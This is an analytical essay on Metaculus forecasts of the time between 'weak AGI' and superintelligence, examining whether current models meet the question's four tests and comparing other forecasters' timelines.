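From July 2025 to mid-2026, the median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence stayed close to 30 months. The median date for weak AGI, where the gap begins, has hardly changed since late 2024.

| When | Median gap | Interquartile range | Gap forecasters | Median date for weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 | 283 | October 2027 |
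| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.15 to 120 | 320 | |
| Late October 2025 | 32.6 to 32.8 months | 9.46 to 135 | 332 | 27 September to 17 October 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 | 357 | 3 September 2027 |

Since July 2025, when Metaculus showed a median of 29.9 months, the medians have all been within five months of one another, while the middle half of the mid-2026 forecast spans 109 months. A very small number of people could have caused the changes. By the rule of thumb that √n new forecasts can shift a median, 18 were enough in October 2025, and 25 people joined between then and mid-2026.

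On the oracle question, the median rose from 19.1 months in February 2025, when Metaculus counted 233 forecasters, to 22.4 months in October, when it counted 240. The upper quartile rose much more, from 98 months to 159. Apparently, seven new forecasters, or a few existing ones who changed their minds, can move the upper quartile by five years.

### A steady date while AI improved

The steady date for weak AGI is more surprising, because AI improved enormously in the meantime. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Metaculus users did react to AI progress in their strong AGI forecasts, moving the median from June 2033 to November 2030 between October 2025 and mid-2026. Over the same months, the weak AGI median moved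 by three to six weeks. It had moved by almost three weeks within a few days in October 2025.

The interquartile range of the weak AGI forecast did shrink, from about five years to about three, mostly because the upper quartile moved from May 2031 to November 2029.

The most likely explanation is that the date no longer depends much on how capable AI is. If current systems can already do most of what the four tests require, a better model won't bring the date closer. The date then depends on whether anyone will run the tests under the right conditions.

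### The four tests and current systems

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, thinks the Atari game is the only weak AGI criterion AI has yet to meet. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. AI very probably has all three abilities by now, but none of these results quite meets the written criteria.

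The Turing test result presumably comes from a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego. Each judge spent five minutes typing with both a person and a program, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. The judges were students and paid online participants, but Metaculus' administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

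Such a judge can also easily identify a commercial model by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because the model will refuse in stiff language that sounds nothing like an ordinary person. A developer could train a model to answer more naturally, but only by building a system specially for the test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but for the Turing test it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

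In 2020, GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on the original Winograd schemas, which contain statistical giveaways, but below 80% on Winogrande, the harder set specified in the criteria. OpenAI reported a Winogrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, just under the 90% threshold. Models have improved so much since then that a current one would almost certainly pass, though developers now rarely report scores on such an old test.

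GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, also in 2023, when about 600 would have been enough. AI's mathematical ability is no longer in reasonable doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, found by one of its models. The obstacle is the question's limit on SAT exams in the training data. Language models learn from much of the public internet, which includes many old SAT papers, and developers rarely disclose exactly what they used. A company may therefore be unable to show that its model meets the SAT condition, even if the model can produce such a proof. Complying would take a lot of work for a forecasting question, because the company would have to filter out the exams before training a large model.

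In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) ran a specialised program called Go-Explore on the 24-room first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached in the game, picks one, returns to it and explores from there. Carlson gave it 60 million frames, which at 60 frames a second is about 278 hours of play, nearly three times the 100 hours that the criteria allow.

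Go-Explore also breaks the criteria by using more than the screen and ordinary controls. It returns to an earlier situation by reloading a saved copy of the game, and it sorts situations by features that people chose in advance, such as the keys the player holds. Carlson added a bonus for exploring around rooms that the program had encircled but never entered. With the bonus, the program entered such a room sooner in five of six comparisons, but these rooms are rare in this game and the score did not improve.

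A general-purpose model might learn the game much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

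This is good evidence that current AI can learn a new game quickly, but *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precise timing. The game dates from 1984, so a language model has probably read walkthroughs of it, and people could dispute whether it had learned from the screen. No developer seems to have published an attempt by such a model to reach all 24 rooms.

### One system, and somebody to test it

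Another problem with Mollick's list is that it names three different models, while the criteria require a single system. A bettor on the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this rule and *Montezuma's Revenge* as reasons to bet on no. When the market opened, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. By that date, the median had moved to about two years later.

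One current model could plausibly have all four abilities. But the Loebner Prize has lapsed, so to check this, somebody would have to organise an equivalent contest with capable judges and put the same system through the other three tests.

A developer could settle the question without a demonstration by credibly stating that its system can pass. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said it "has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Their statements therefore don't settle the Metaculus question, which requires a claim about four particular tasks. OpenAI has little to gain from making that claim, and to be believed it would have to say how many SAT exams were in its training data.

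### How a late pass shortens the gap

Suppose a model released in September 2026 could pass all four tests, but nobody tries until September 2028, when a newer model passes in the month of its release. The first superintelligent AI appears in March 2029. The gap is 30 months if counted from the first system that could have passed, and 6 months if counted from the first that did. With the same progress in AI, the gap could be zero if nobody tried before March 2029, because the superintelligent AI might then be the first system to take the tests.

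Metaculus can correct for this by backdating weak AGI. If the judges decide in 2028 that the 2026 model already qualified, the gap is 30 months again. But they would need good evidence about that model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put only 1.2% on a gap of less than a day. They don't seem to think weak AGI arrived long ago, since the mid-2026 forecast had a quarter of its probability below 8.45 months. Anyone who dates weak AGI to GPT-4.5, from February 2025, would have known by July 2026 that the gap was at least 16 months, unless they thought superintelligence had arrived as well. Some of the forecasts may be old, though.

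### Narrow tests and fixed goalposts

Critics say the definition wouldn't identify general intelligence even if somebody ran the tests. All four tasks are quite short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to replace most office workers because it can't manage work that takes days or weeks. A system could also automate much of the world's office work and never count as weak AGI because nobody had tested it on an Atari game.

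Another complaint is that forecasters answer the question's title and ignore its criteria. The "key factors" that Metaculus lets users suggest and vote on are weak evidence for this, since voting on them is separate from forecasting. In late October 2025, the top factor on the weak AGI question was a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. An AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, apparently a joke, had 22. AI agents that reliably complete more than 50 steps had one vote, and two factors about computing and power supply had none. None of the five concerned the tests in the criteria, which are the Turing test, Winograd schemas, the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

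The best argument for keeping the old tests is that they are fixed. People tend to decide that whatever a machine has just learned to do never required intelligence, but a definition from January 2020 can't change to exclude it. AGI Society notes that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists. The proposals range from Turing's original game to ten varied tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would consider success at eight strong evidence of generality. Someone free to choose among such tests in 2026 could easily find one that suits their opinion. Fixed criteria also make a forecast from 2022 comparable with one from 2026.

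This defence works better for the date question than for the gap question. The old tests can show that AI has done what people in 2020 considered hard. But they are useful for marking the start of the gap only if somebody applies them at about the time AI becomes able to pass, and so far nobody has.

### Forecasts with other start and end points

Other forecasters measure from a more meaningful starting point. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. His "superhuman gap" runs from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, with a different AI allowed for each field. His "Bostromian superintelligence gap" also starts at AGI but ends later, when an AI could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories.

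Tom Davidson, whose AGI matches human professionals at cognitive tasks, stops the clock at AI that is very significantly better than humans at them.

| Forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus gap question, mid-2026 | 8.45 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |
| Alexander's superhuman gap | 12 months | 48 months | 120 months |
| Alexander's Bostromian gap | 24 months | 120 months | 600 months |
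| Davidson, AGI to superintelligence | | Less than 12 months (best guess) | |

Alexander's superhuman gap looks fairly similar to the Metaculus forecast, but he starts counting from a much later date. He gives AGI, as he defines it, an even chance of arriving by 2034. Adding his median gap of four years puts superhuman AI in about 2038, and combining his full forecasts rather than their medians would probably make it later. Even 2038 is more than ten years after the Metaculus median date for weak AGI, whereas Metaculus expects superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI.

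Alexander argues that the superhuman gap will be short because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everybody. The gap could be longer because there is less training data from the very best people and computing power could run short. AI's abilities are also uneven, so it may beat experts by being superhuman in some respects while remaining idiotic in others.

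Davidson expects a much shorter gap, assuming people don't choose to slow down, because AGI would supply a huge amount of labour for AI research. But in the same 2023 work, he gave about even odds that under three years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. That would put superintelligence three or four years after the 20% system. If weak AGI is about as capable as that system, his view is fairly close to the Metaculus median.

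The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an entirely intellectual end point. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the dates of two milestones on the way there:

- A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would choose its automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.
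- "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The main reason for these early dates was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

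On these forecasts, there is about an even chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything within four months of September 2027, the Metaculus median date for a system that can pass a school mathematics exam and play an Atari game. Such top-expert-dominating AI falls short of superintelligence, so the two forecasts can both be right, but it would be surprising if the remaining step took another two years. The Metaculus forecast and Alexander's odds also predate METR's report. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, so he may well expect AGI sooner now.

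### The record of AI forecasters

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by several groups and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

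Todd didn't score the Metaculus crowd, which has erred in the other direction on weak AGI. Its median dates of mid-2025 and October 2025 both passed with the question still open. That proves little, because a question should still be open at its median date half the time, and these two forecasts were closely related. Still, forecasters can easily underestimate how long it takes for someone to run a test, as well as how fast AI improves.

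If forecasters keep making both mistakes, superintelligence will arrive earlier than they expect and the official date of weak AGI will be later than they expect, so the measured gap would be shorter than 28 months. It could still be longer if Metaculus backdates weak AGI to a model from 2025 or 2026, or if the definition of superintelligence includes physical skills that AI is slow to master.
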